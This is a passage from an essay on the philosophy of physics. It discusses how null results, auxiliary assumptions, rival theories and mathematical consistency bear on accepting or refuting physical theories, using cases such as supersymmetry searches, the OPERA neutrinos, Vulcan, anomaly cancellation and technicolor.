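But the rejoinder is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say how much a negative result lowers a theory's probability. Measuring the excluded area on a graph doesn't help, because that area depends on the scale of the axes. Suppose a theory predicts a new particle with a mass between 100 and 10,000 GeV, and an experiment excludes everything below 1,000 GeV. If equal intervals of mass are equally probable, the experiment has excluded 9% of the theory's probability. If equal ratios are equally probable,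 so that the particle is as likely to be between 100 and 1,000 GeV as between 1,000 and 10,000 GeV, it has excluded half. A theory that had a 50% probability before the experiment falls to 48% on the first assumption and to 33% on the second. If the mass has no upper limit, physicists can't spread the probability evenly on either assumption without choosing a cut-off.

In *Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?*, Balázs, Buckley and colleagues (2012) make the choice of weights explicit. Physicists often report that an experiment has ruled out large parts of a parameter space, but classical statistical tests assign no weight to regions of that space, so they give "large" no meaning. In Bayesian terms, it means a large share of the prior probability. Balázs and colleagues used two sets of weights to compare the Standard Model plus a dark matter particle with a supersymmetric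 model that has few free parameters, whose main mass parameters they kept below 2,000 GeV. With either set, a 2011 search for partner particles at the Large Hadron Collider roughly halved the odds on the supersymmetric model, so f was about one half. Adding limits on the Higgs boson from an earlier collider, LEP, and the first signs of the Higgs itself brought the total reduction in the odds to a factor of 185 or 197, depending on the weights.

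The two sets of weights agree closely on f when the calculation includes a disputed measurement of the muon's magnetism. When Balázs and colleagues left that measurement out, the total factor shrank to about 8 with one set of weights and 26 with the other. The muon measurement favours light partner particles, so including it had concentrated the model's probability in the region that later experiments excluded. How much we learn from those experiments therefore depends on the weights and on how far we trust the muon measurement. It also depends on what other experiments have already excluded. The dark matter detector XENON100 made almost no difference in this calculation, because its limits mostly covered a region that the Higgs searches had already excluded. Such repetition still gives some reassurance if experimenters sometimes make mistakes, but the calculation assumed that they don't.

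The width of an excluded range can also overstate how much a negative result teaches, as Strassler's own example of the Higgs shows. Balázs and colleagues estimate that precision measurements of other particles had already favoured a Higgs mass of roughly 64 to 125 GeV. Excluding much heavier masses therefore reduced the Standard Model's probability by less than the width of the excluded range suggests.

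Strassler was right that the LHCb measurement that started the argument did little harm, though not for the reason he first gave. In a later post, *Remember That "Blow" to Supersymmetry (And Other Theories)?*, Strassler (2012) wrote that no theory had "suffered a scratch". For one supersymmetric model, f was close to zero; he pointed out that a graph of its surviving versions looked almost the same before and after the measurement.

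The share also depends on which claim people are testing. Strassler emphasizes that the Large Hadron Collider can't test supersymmetry in general, because the partner particles might be far too heavy for any collider to produce. It tests the narrower claim that supersymmetry explains why the Higgs boson is so light, which is much less likely to survive a series of null results. Strassler told a reader that no single experiment would rule this claim out, but that it would "gradually become less and less believable".

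## Can an experiment refute a theory that has no rival?

A null result counts against a theory only if the experiment worked as its designers believed. Every test has a condition of this kind, because no theory yields a prediction on its own. Physicists also need auxiliary assumptions about the apparatus, the surroundings and any other forces at work. When a prediction fails, they can therefore argue only as follows:

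1. If the theory and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, then the prediction is true.
2. The prediction is false.
3. Therefore the theory is false, or at least one auxiliary assumption is.

When a prediction fails, logic alone can't show whether the theory or one of the auxiliary assumptions used to derive the prediction is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. If it had no solution, a defender could keep any theory forever by blaming something else each time. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that scientists can often find evidence that bears separately on the theory or on an auxiliary assumption. Deutsch also accepts the logical point, but rejects the idea that it makes scientific progress impossible.

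### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos had moved faster than relativity allows. Neutrinos are very light particles that rarely interact with matter. These had travelled about 730 km through rock from CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, and seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have. The discrepancy was about six standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a discrepancy that large roughly once in a billion experiments.

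The calculation relied on the measured distance, the clocks at both ends, the delay in every cable and a statistical method. Critics suspected the statistical method. Each pulse of protons that produced neutrinos lasted about 10,500 nanoseconds, so nobody knew when a given neutrino had set out, and the experimenters had to compare the timing of thousands of neutrinos with the shape of the pulses. Within weeks CERN supplied pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long. The neutrinos still seemed early, so the statistical method wasn't at fault.

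The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes two timing errors in the experiment. An optical fibre 8.3 km long carried a time signal from the surface to the detector's clock. In December 2011 the experimenters found that the signal took 73.2 nanoseconds longer to arrive than it had in 2006 and 2007. A badly connected cable was letting too little light through, and the electronics responded late to the weaker signal. The detector's clock was therefore behind, which made the neutrinos look early. The clock also ran slightly fast between signals, which partly offset the first error.

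Cosmic rays provided an independent check. Some of the muons they produce crossed OPERA and then LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The difference between the times recorded by the two detectors had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back when the repair was made in December 2011. This comparison didn't involve the neutrino beam, so it was evidence about the clock alone. After the corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 7 to 8 nanoseconds each, which is compatible with their travelling at the speed of light.

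### Neptune and Mercury

Auxiliary assumptions can also concern what else is in the sky. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the path of Uranus, assuming that they knew of every planet large enough to matter. When Uranus strayed from that path, Leverrier and Adams gave up that assumption and kept Newton's law of gravity. In 1846 Galle found Neptune close to where Leverrier had said it would be.

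Leverrier later tried the same approach with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun, mainly because other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Leverrier reported that this point moved faster than their combined pull could explain. Later measurements put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Leverrier proposed that an unseen planet, or several smaller bodies, orbited inside Mercury's path. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but never confirmed a sighting.

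In 1915 Einstein explained the excess with general relativity, which replaces Newton's law. In that theory, the closest point of an orbit advances on each circuit by an extra angle of

6πGM / [a(1 − e²)c²]

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, a and e the size and elongation of the orbit, and c the speed of light. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and the total comes to 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no number left to adjust, because astronomers and physicists had already measured all of these.

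Leverrier's proposal of Vulcan, like his proposal of Neptune, was a definite claim that astronomers could check with telescopes, not an empty excuse. His reasoning was much the same in both cases, and only the searches showed that Neptune existed and Vulcan didn't.

### Elimination by comparison

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, uses these two cases to argue that scientists never refute a theory in isolation. They eliminate it when it gives the data a far lower average probability than a rival does. The average runs over all the values that the theory's adjustable numbers could take, weighted by how probable each value was beforehand:

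P(data | theory) = ∫ P(data | θ, theory) P(θ | theory) dθ

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers. Auxiliary assumptions count as part of the theory, so Costa compares general relativity with "Newton plus Vulcan" rather than with Newton's law alone. A null result multiplies the odds on a speculative theory by 1 − f, a factor that comes from the same kind of average.

The Mercury calculation shows how this penalizes an ad hoc repair. Costa takes the uncertainty of the measured excess to be 0.5 arcseconds. General relativity predicts 43 arcseconds, so it gives the observed value a probability density of about 0.8 per arcsecond. A Vulcan with the right mass and orbit would also produce 43 arcseconds, but Newton's theory doesn't determine that mass or orbit. Costa therefore spreads Vulcan's possible effect over a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds. Averaged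 over that curve, the density at 43 is only about 0.002, so the measurement favours general relativity by a factor of about 400.

The factor depends on the width of the curve, but even the width most favourable to Vulcan for a curve of this shape, 43 arcseconds, leaves general relativity ahead by a factor of about 140. However, a physicist who had thought Einstein's theory a thousand times less probable than some unseen matter near the Sun could reasonably have continued to favour unseen matter given either factor.

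The failed searches count for much more. Costa treats them as a measurement of Vulcan's effect that gave zero, with an uncertainty of 5 arcseconds. An effect as large as 43 arcseconds then becomes so improbable that the density falls to about 10⁻¹⁸, and general relativity leads by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. This factor is much less certain than the conclusion, because the uncertainty of 5 arcseconds is an illustrative figure, not one that astronomers measured. If it were 10 arcseconds, the same calculation would give a factor of about two million, which would still be enough to convince almost anyone.

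For Neptune, Costa follows a reconstruction by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. It compares the hypothesis that an unseen planet disturbed Uranus with the hypothesis that the deviations were only noise. The data multiply the odds on the planet by

(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[½ z² λ/(1 + λ)]

where z measures how closely the deviations follow the pattern that such a planet would cause, and λ measures how large its effects might plausibly be compared with the noise. The first factor is the penalty for adding a planet of unknown size. If λ is 99, it divides the odds by 10. A weak match, with z equal to 1, doesn't make up for this, and the odds on the planet fall to about a sixth of what they were. If z is 5, they rise by a factor of about 24,000. An added assumption therefore has to earn its place by fitting the data much better than chance would.

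This explains why it was reasonable to add Neptune, but not fully why it was reasonable to keep Newton's theory. Some astronomers had wondered whether gravity departs from Newton's law at great distances. Costa asserts that Newton's theory with the extra planet was far more probable than any rival, but the calculation compares it only with noise.

### Lakatos on good and bad repairs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) had already tried to distinguish good repairs from bad ones without using probabilities. He thought that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that they protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they are willing to change. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions that turn out to be correct, and degenerating if they only shield the core from awkward results. By this standard, adding Neptune was progressive,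 because Galle found the planet close to its predicted position. Adding Vulcan also led to a new prediction, but it failed.

Lakatos gave refutations a much smaller role than Popper did. He wrote that all programmes "grow in a permanent ocean of anomalies" and that a few stunning predictions are enough to tilt the balance (quoted in a reader's comment on Gelman's 2015 blog post *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation*). The supersymmetry programme would therefore be in trouble if theorists kept moving the predicted masses out of reach while none of their new predictions succeeded, but not merely because a search for the particles failed. Hossenfelder makes a similar complaint about particle theorists, but Lakatos's criterion applies to the whole programme rather than to the latest model to fail.

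Costa suggests that average probability quantifies Lakatos's distinction, since a good repair raises it and a fine-tuned one lowers it. But the two standards can disagree, because Lakatos wanted predictions of things nobody expected, whereas the average doesn't depend on whether the theory came before the data. Astronomers had known about Mercury's excess for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it, and Costa's calculation counts it in full. This seems right for general relativity, which Einstein couldn't adjust to fit. But the calculation also can't show whether a theorist chose a convenient range for θ after seeing the data.

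### Deutsch on crucial tests

Deutsch agrees that refutation needs a rival, but he rejects the probabilities. In his account, scientists refute a theory when it has become a bad explanation and a rival explains well everything the theory was meant to explain. Without a good rival, an unexpected result can only make the theory problematic. That may be a reason to look for a replacement or for a mistake in the experiment, but it isn't yet a reason to drop the theory. Denying the theory doesn't provide a rival, because "gravity is not due to the curvature of spacetime" explains nothing. On this view, Mercury's orbit made Newton's theory problematic in 1859 and helped to refute it only after 1915.

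A crucial test is therefore possible only when scientists have at least two good explanations of the same thing. Ideally, every possible result would make all but one of them problematic. Deutsch calls such tests the centrepiece of scientific experimentation, but thinks opportunities for them are uncommon because scientists typically have one good explanation or none.

A rival can even make it possible to refute a theory that has never made a false prediction. Suppose one theory predicts that an experiment will always give result A, while another predicts only that A, B or C can happen. Getting A fifty times in a row wouldn't contradict the second theory, but only the first can explain why B and C never happened, so Deutsch counts the second as refuted. Costa's method would give no answer here until someone assigned probabilities to A, B and C.

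Deutsch rejects the probabilistic account for two main reasons. First, when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the background assumptions, so he denies that the result logically requires anyone to change their degree of belief in the theory. Costa can reply that those assumptions are already part of what the calculation compares. Deutsch's second reason is harder to answer. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so at least one is false, and he presumes that both are. Yet physicists rightly expect both to predict the next experiment correctly, because neither has a rival that explains as much. If scientists expect their best theories to be false, a high probability of truth can't be what makes those theories good.

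By Deutsch's definition, the Standard Model can serve as a rival to some speculative theories in particle physics but not to others. It is a rival to a theory that adds an unmotivated Z′ boson. The Z′ was never meant to explain anything that the Standard Model doesn't, so a failed search leaves no reason to keep it. Supersymmetry, however, was meant to explain why the Higgs boson is so light, which the Standard Model doesn't explain. Failed searches could make the supersymmetric explanation problematic, but they couldn't refute it if the Standard Model were the only alternative. Physicists can therefore reject a badly motivated theory more easily than a well-motivated one, which may be part of why they learn less from doing so.

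### Improbable data are not impossible data

The physicist Giulio D'Agostini gives a reason to think that even a very improbable result counts against a theory only if the theory has a rival. Most theories in physics, combined with a description of the detector, give every possible reading some probability. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, for example, the curve never reaches zero, so no reading strictly contradicts the theory. In *From Observations to Hypotheses* (D'Agostini, 2004), he writes that scientists rarely encounter a strict refutation, which requires data that have exactly zero probability under the theory.

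Data that are extremely improbable under a theory don't by themselves show that the theory is false, even for practical purposes. If someone tosses a fair coin a million times, the most probable total, exactly 500,000 heads, has a probability of only about 0.0008. Every possible total is therefore improbable, so improbability alone can't be evidence that the coin is unfair.

D'Agostini illustrates the alternative with three random number generators. One of them, chosen at random, has produced the number 3. The first generator follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a standard significance test would exclude it with 99.7% confidence. But the other two generators don't produce numbers near 3 very often either. If all three were equally likely to be chosen, the probability that the first one produced the number is 2.3%. This is low, but several times higher than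 the 0.3% that someone might wrongly infer from the test.

### Finding a failure with no alternative in hand

Gelman and Shalizi think Bayesian methods are important and useful, but they deny that testing a model means comparing its probability with a rival's. They write that in social science everyone knows all the models are false. Comparing the probabilities of only the models on a list will favour whichever comes closest to the data, even if all of them are badly wrong.

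Statisticians can check a model without comparing it to a rival. They fit the model to the real data, simulate many new data sets from it, and choose a feature to compare, such as a trend that the model treats as noise. If the real data differ from nearly all the simulations in that feature, the model has failed.

Gelman and the political scientist Gary King had found such a failure while studying how redrawing the electoral districts of American state legislatures affected partisan bias, the advantage that one party gets from the way votes turn into seats. They began with the usual assumption that redrawing shifts the bias by a constant amount, but a graph showed that this was wrong. The old bias closely predicted the new bias where the districts had stayed the same, but predicted it much less well where they had been redrawn. They then built a model that allowed for this difference, and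 found that redrawing mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favoured. The graph revealed the failure before they had an alternative, and suggested one.

Gelman and Shalizi think the same happens in physics. By 1900 Newtonian physics faced several difficulties, including Mercury's orbit and the light that hot bodies emit. They argue that even before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics, it was clear that something in physics would have to change. They also cite the conflict between general relativity and the Standard Model, a quantum theory, as proof that people can know a theory is wrong without having a replacement. Deutsch uses almost the same example to show why physicists should keep relying on such theories.

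The two positions therefore differ less than they seem to. Without a rival theory, physicists can discover that something is wrong, but they usually can't stop using the theory they have. Astronomers in 1900 still had to calculate the positions of planets, and Newton's law was the best means they had. D'Agostini also admits to calculating a standard measure of the distance between a model and the data to judge whether an alternative is worth looking for. He objects only to treating it as a measure of confidence in the model.

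But a failed check doesn't solve the Duhem-Quine problem, because the check tests the theory and its auxiliary assumptions together. In the study of legislatures, the pattern in the graph pointed to one assumption. Physicists in 1900 knew that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell from Mercury's orbit alone whether it was the law of gravity or the list of planets. The anomaly was still useful to Einstein because its size was known. Any new theory of gravity would have to produce the 43 arcseconds per century or allow for another cause that did.

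### The odds against OPERA

The OPERA result was also a failed check with no good alternative, and it did reveal a false assumption, though not the one reported in the news. Amelino-Camelia (2012), in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, recalls that physicists informally put the odds against it at ten thousand to one, even while they wrote more than 200 papers about it in six months. Experience accounted for about a thousand to one, because most shocking results turn out to be mistakes. (Misleading experiments on beta decay had confused theorists in the 1950s.) The rest came from neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987, which had much lower energies and matched the speed of light to within about two parts in a billion. The OPERA neutrinos seemed to exceed it by about two parts in a hundred thousand, so any new law would have had to depend on energy in a contrived way.

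These odds are a problem for Deutsch. Until the experimenters found the cable, the leading alternative to faster-than-light neutrinos was "an unknown error somewhere", which is a bad explanation by his criteria because it could account for anything. Yet physicists were right to think it much more likely. He could answer that they didn't need odds to decide what to do next, since checking the apparatus was the obvious step anyway. That may be true in this case, but it would be less convincing if physicists had been able to afford only a few checks.

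Some theorists went further and claimed to have refuted OPERA's measurement, arguing that such fast neutrinos would have disturbed other processes that experimenters had already measured. As Amelino-Camelia points out, they assumed that any departure from relativity would single out one frame of reference. The Duhem-Quine problem therefore applied to their refutation of OPERA as well as to OPERA's apparent refutation of relativity.

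Amelino-Camelia also asks what it would have taken to overturn the speed limit itself, and imagines physicists confirming the result in a vacuum and over many distances. Varying the distance would have been especially informative, because a late clock makes neutrinos look early by the same amount however far they travel, while neutrinos that outrun light gain more time the farther they go. Physicists could have told the two apart without any theory of why neutrinos might be so fast, so the rival that a test requires can be as simple as a different value for the speed.

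## How far does mathematical consistency limit the candidates?

A theory that contradicts itself fails even if no experiment refutes it and no rival replaces it. Physicists who value experiments for narrowing the range of consistent models therefore start from a list that calculation has already shortened. If calculation could reduce the list to one theory, experiments would have little left to decide. So far, calculation has constrained some details very tightly and left others, including some of the most basic, completely open.

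### What a consistent theory must do

Quantum mechanics predicts probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes of a collision must add up to one, a requirement called unitarity. Relativity also requires that observers moving at different speeds agree about those probabilities, and that no influence travel faster than light.

It is hard to meet both requirements at once for particles that carry forces. The equations for the photon, for instance, describe more kinds of vibration than real light has, and some of the extra ones would have negative probabilities. A symmetry of the equations, called gauge symmetry, makes the extra vibrations cancel out of every prediction. An anomaly is a quantum effect that spoils a symmetry the equations would otherwise have. If it spoils a gauge symmetry, the extra vibrations no longer cancel, and the theory stops giving sensible probabilities.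 Each type of matter particle can contribute to such an anomaly, so the contributions have to add up to zero.

### Charges that must add up to zero

Up quarks, down quarks, electrons and one type of neutrino make up the first of three known generations of particles. The other two are heavier copies. The left-handed particles (roughly, those whose spin points against their direction of motion) form pairs called doublets, the up quark with the down quark and the neutrino with the electron. Each quark also comes in three varieties, which physicists call colours. One of the anomalies is proportional to the total electric charge of a generation's doublets:

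3 × (2/3 − 1/3) + (0 − 1) = 0

The quarks contribute +1 and the other two particles −1. *On a Dynamical Origin for Fermion Generations* shows that with N colours the total would be N/3 − 1, which is zero only if N is three. *Field Theory and Standard Model* points out that a Standard Model with no quarks, or with four quark colours, is therefore inconsistent.

The full set of conditions is stricter. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) lists four equations for the five numbers, called hypercharges, that determine the electric charges in a generation. Choosing the electron's hypercharge fixes the rest. The same lectures note that the Standard Model satisfies these equations even though its founders didn't design it to, since physicists discovered anomalies only around 1969.

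However, these results depend on what else physicists hold fixed. Five colours would also work if the quarks had charges of 3/5 and −2/5, since 5 × (3/5 − 2/5) − 1 = 0. Even with three colours, quarks could have whole-number charges that differ from colour to colour. Iliopoulos (2025), in *From Many Models to ONE THEORY*, counts this alternative as equally free of anomalies. Physicists needed experiments to decide between whole-number charges and charges in thirds.

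Anomalies were most useful when the list of particles was incomplete. Experimenters found the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, in 1975, and the bottom quark two years later. The tau and its neutrino contribute −1 to the anomaly, and the three colours of bottom quark contribute another −1. To cancel these, a missing partner had to contribute +2, or a charge of 2/3 for each colour. *Indian Contributions to LHC Theory* (2023) calls this the most compelling reason to believe in the top quark before experimenters found it in 1995. But a particle's contribution doesn't depend on its mass, and *The Top Quark, QCD, and New Physics* observes that anomaly cancellation allowed the top quark to have any mass. The top quark turned out to be about 40 times as heavy as the bottom quark, and experimenters needed nearly two decades to find it.

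These equations also don't fix the number of generations. The contributions from each complete generation add up to zero, so a universe with one generation or five would satisfy them. Theorists can derive the number three by assuming more. In the model described in *Doubly-Charged Bileptons at the LHC* (2020), the anomalies cancel only between generations, so the number must be a multiple of three, and the observed weakening of the strong force at high energies rules out six or more. *Number of Fermion Generations Derived from Anomaly Cancellation* obtains three by assuming two extra dimensions of space and identical generations. Both derivations rest on unconfirmed assumptions, whereas experimenters have counted the types of light neutrino directly.

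### Something had to appear near 1 TeV

Physicists also used unitarity to make a prediction about the W particle, which carries the weak force. Because the W has mass, it can vibrate along its direction of motion as well as across it. Logan (2022), in *Lectures on perturbative unitarity and decoupling in Higgs physics*, works out what happens when two W particles vibrating along their direction of motion collide. Several processes contribute, and each contribution to the amplitude (the quantity whose square gives the probability) grows as the fourth power of the energy. The Standard Model relates the strengths of these processes so that the fastest-growing terms cancel, but without a Higgs boson, a term that grows as the square of the energy remains.

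Physicists divide the amplitude into parts with different amounts of angular momentum. Since no more can come out of a collision than went in, the real part of each, in suitable units, can't exceed 1/2. For the part with no angular momentum, Logan estimates

a₀ ≈ E² / (16πv²)

where E is the energy of the collision and v is about 246 GeV, a value that physicists know from the strength of the weak force. This reaches 1/2 when E is √(8π) × v, or about 1.2 TeV (1,200 GeV). At higher energies, the calculation gives impossible probabilities.

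An exact calculation would never give a probability above one. The error comes from the approximation, which assumes that W particles interact weakly. Physicists could therefore conclude that either a new particle would cancel the growth or W particles would begin to interact so strongly that the approximation failed. The threshold is also approximate. *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs* (2015) uses a looser criterion and puts it at about 3 TeV.

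A Higgs boson cancels the growing term and leaves a₀ with a constant size of m²/(8πv²), where m is the mass of the Higgs. This stays below 1/2 only if m is less than about 870 GeV. Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker derived a limit of this kind, about 1 TeV, in 1977. *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs* calls the argument a "No-Lose Theorem" and says that physicists relied on it heavily to justify building the Large Hadron Collider.

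The argument that consistency singles out the Higgs boson assumes that the interactions stay weak, but in the rival theories they become strong. Iliopoulos describes how Chris Llewellyn Smith asked in 1973 whether physicists could have deduced the Standard Model by requiring a theory to behave well at high energies. Starting from an older theory of the weak force, Llewellyn Smith found that he had to add force-carrying particles, particular couplings among them, an extra particle without spin, and definite relations between the masses and couplings, which together amount to the Standard Model. Iliopoulos concedes that such a search succeeds partly because people already know the answer.

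### Technicolor and the Higgs boson

The best-known rival was technicolor, which proposed a new force resembling the strong force that binds quarks. Particles bound together by this new force would take the place of an elementary Higgs boson.

Technicolor could satisfy unitarity in a way already seen in nature. Particles called pions also seem to scatter too strongly as their energy rises, but another particle, the rho meson, delays the problem. *Discovering Technicolor* (2011) scales this example up and finds that a similar technicolor particle with a mass of 1.5 TeV could postpone the violation to 4 TeV or more. *WW Scattering in Walking Technicolor* (2008) finds that a modified version of technicolor could satisfy unitarity up to 3 to 4 TeV without any new particle below 1 TeV. At higher energies, other effects of technicolor's strong force would have to preserve unitarity.

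Data already counted against technicolor before the LHC started. According to *Strong gauge boson scattering at the LHC* (2009), the theory's basic problems were that it predicted quarks would change type too often and had too large an effect on precision measurements. Theorists responded by developing a modified version called "walking" technicolor.

In July 2012 ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the collider, announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV. In the same month Matsuzaki and Yamawaki (2012), in *Is 125 GeV techni-dilaton found at LHC?*, argued that it could be the techni-dilaton, a light particle that walking technicolor predicts. They found that the data favoured this interpretation, mainly because the particle seemed to decay into pairs of photons somewhat more often than a Standard Model Higgs should.

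Physicists decided between them by measuring the particle's properties. *125 GeV Technidilaton at the LHC* (2013) already acknowledged that the particle's couplings, spin and parity were almost consistent with the Standard Model. *Discovering Walking Technicolor at LHC and Lattice* (2013) described the original technicolor as "over-killed (three times !)", the third time by the 125 GeV particle. It still defended the walking version, and argued that the techni-dilaton would couple to known particles more weakly than the Higgs does. By 2022 ATLAS and CMS had measured the couplings to the W and Z particles to better than 10% and found that they agreed with the Standard Model. The excess of photon pairs had also faded.

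The agreement matters for unitarity too, because the growing term cancels completely only if the Higgs couples to W particles with exactly the predicted strength. If the coupling were 5% too weak, Logan's estimate would fail again near 4 TeV. A Higgs made of smaller parts is therefore still possible, provided it closely resembles an elementary one.

Physicists have no comparable guarantee for the next collider. *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs* finds that, with a Standard Model Higgs in place, only one theorem guaranteeing new physics remains. It concerns gravity and applies at energies far too high to test.

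### Asking more of consistency

Since 2012 some theorists have tried to derive more limits from general principles. One method concerns particles too heavy for any collider to produce, which would still slightly change how lighter ones interact. Theorists can list the possible changes, each with an adjustable number, without knowing what the heavy particles are. If no influence travels faster than light, scattering at low energies is related to a sum over everything that could happen at high energies, weighted by probability. Probabilities can't be negative, so certain combinations of the adjustable numbers can't be either. Physicists call these limits positivity bounds.

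*Full positivity bounds for anomalous quartic gauge couplings in SMEFT* (Chang, Chen and Zhou, 2026) applies the method to 22 numbers that describe collisions among photons and W, Z and Higgs particles. About 0.05255% of the 22-dimensional space satisfies the bounds. That reduction amounts to only about 11 bits of information, the same as learning the signs of 11 of the 22 numbers. The allowed region is a cone with the Standard Model at its tip, so the bounds limit the direction in which nature could depart from the Standard Model but not the distance. They therefore can't exclude a model on the grounds that its effects are too small to see.

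Positivity bounds also depend on more than freedom from contradiction. They assume unitarity, locality and the rule that causes precede effects, which are principles about nature that could be false. Experiments can therefore test the bounds themselves as well as the theories that satisfy them. Liu, Lyu and Wu (2025), in *LHC Shines on Positivity*, propose doing so with pairs of photons, and estimate that the upgraded Large Hadron Collider could test the bounds for new effects with an energy scale of up to about 2 TeV. A violation would be evidence of new particles or forces and also a reason to doubt at least one of these principles.

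Theorists in the swampland programme study which theories could still work when combined with quantum gravity. They call those theories the landscape and the rest the swampland. *Gauge It or Break It* (2026) presents one of the best-supported conditions, that no theory with quantum gravity has an exact global symmetry. Such a symmetry would conserve a quantity that produces no force, but a black hole could swallow objects carrying that quantity and then evaporate without returning it.

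Most swampland conditions are conjectures that theorists support with examples but haven't rigorously proved, as *Exploring String Theory Solutions* (2025) acknowledges. Many of the examples come from string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, so it's hard to tell whether a condition applies to every consistent theory or only to string theory. *Black Holes beyond General Relativity* (2026) calls it a central open question whether other theories of quantum gravity have landscapes. Wells accordingly counts mathematical consistency as an uncontroversial requirement for a theory and staying out of the swampland as a controversial one.

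A third approach, the bootstrap, tries to derive how particles scatter from general principles alone. *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (Wan and Zhou, May 2026) proved that a famous formula for the scattering of strings is the only one that satisfies these principles and a condition borrowed from string theory. *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the borrowed condition with others, chiefly maximal supersymmetry, the largest amount of supersymmetry a theory can have. It again found a unique formula for force-carrying particles like the photon. Gravity required one more assumption, because without it a formula with infinitely many kinds of particle at a single mass also met the conditions.

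These proofs do establish uniqueness, but under assumptions that don't describe the known particles. Experimenters have found no supersymmetry of any kind, and a maximally supersymmetric theory cannot include the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently.

### One theory with countless solutions

Even if string theory were the only consistent theory of quantum gravity, it would still allow many kinds of universe. String theory requires extra dimensions of space, which must be curled up too small to see. Their shape and the fields that thread through them determine which particles and forces exist in the dimensions we see. Theorists can choose the shape and fields in an enormous number of ways.

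The most commonly quoted number of string theory solutions is 10⁵⁰⁰, but the true number may be much larger, according to *String phenomenology from the landscape* (2026). In *The F-theory geometry with most flux vacua*, Taylor and Wang (2015) estimated that a single shape has about 10²⁷²⁰⁰⁰ solutions. A different assumption about the fields lowered their estimate by a factor of 10⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰, to 10²²⁴⁰⁰⁰, and they describe the estimate as very rough. Researchers have also begun to calculate solutions one by one. In *Data analysis of millions of Type IIB flux vacua*, Hamada, Uematsu and Yamazaki (2026) tried about 31 million choices of fields in one simplified model and found 1,296,633 reliable solutions, though they didn't check whether the sizes of the extra dimensions would be stable.

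*Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) points out that none of the estimated 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions of string theory contains the Standard Model, because the estimate leaves out the structures that would produce its matter particles. *A Finite Landscape?* argues that string theory is falsifiable in principle if only a small number of solutions agree with everything experimenters have measured. Nobody knows whether that number is small. If 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions were equally probable, physicists would need about 1,660 bits of information to identify the right one. The requirement of consistency would supply none of that information, because all the solutions already satisfy it.

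### Inconsistent theories that worked

Consistency can also be too strict a requirement. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can occupy only certain orbits. He calculated the orbits with classical physics, which also implies that an orbiting electron gives off light, loses energy and quickly falls into the nucleus. Bohr stipulated that electrons in the allowed orbits don't do this. He then calculated the pattern of colours in hydrogen's light from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant, and correctly attributed to helium some spectral lines that astronomers had assigned to hydrogen. Lakatos used Bohr's atom as an example of a research programme that progressed on inconsistent foundations.

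Although every statement follows from a contradiction, Bohr's model made specific predictions because Bohr specified where the classical laws applied and where they didn't. This arguably removed the contradiction, since the model no longer included all of classical physics. But nobody could explain why the laws should stop applying where he said they did until physicists found quantum mechanics.

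General relativity and quantum theory conflict at very high energies. If physicists treat gravity like the other forces, the amplitude for two gravitons (hypothetical particles of gravity) to scatter grows with energy, much as it does for W particles without a Higgs boson. The calculation fails at around 10¹⁹ GeV, about a million billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. At lower energies physicists can still use both theories. Before they found the Higgs boson in 2012, they used the Standard Model in the same way, because calculations without a Higgs failed only above 1 TeV.

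Whether an inconsistent theory is worth testing depends on where the contradiction lies. Testing a Standard Model with four colours of quark would be pointless, because an anomaly undermines all its predictions. If a theory fails only at very high energies, its predictions at lower energies are still definite and could be wrong, so they are worth testing.

Theorists can also be mistaken about whether a theory is inconsistent. In the 1950s Lev Landau noticed that in every quantum field theory then known, the interactions seemed to grow stronger without limit as the energy rose. He concluded that all such theories were inconsistent unless their particles didn't interact, and that the standard method for describing the strong force was "dead and must be buried". His authority helped to discredit quantum field theory, and most particle physicists ignored some of its most useful methods until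 the end of the 1960s. In 1973 theorists found that in some field theories the interactions weaken as the energy rises, and one of these is now the accepted theory of the strong force. Iliopoulos thinks Landau was right about quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, which probably needs a deeper theory at extreme energies. Yet the prediction of quantum electrodynamics for the electron's magnetism agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion.

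## When have experiments left a single candidate standing?

Sometimes so few candidates are consistent that experiments can rule out all but one. Physicists did this when they worked out the form of the weak force, chose among theories of weak neutral currents, and counted the light neutrinos. In the first case, they accepted the wrong candidate for several years.

### The five forms of beta decay

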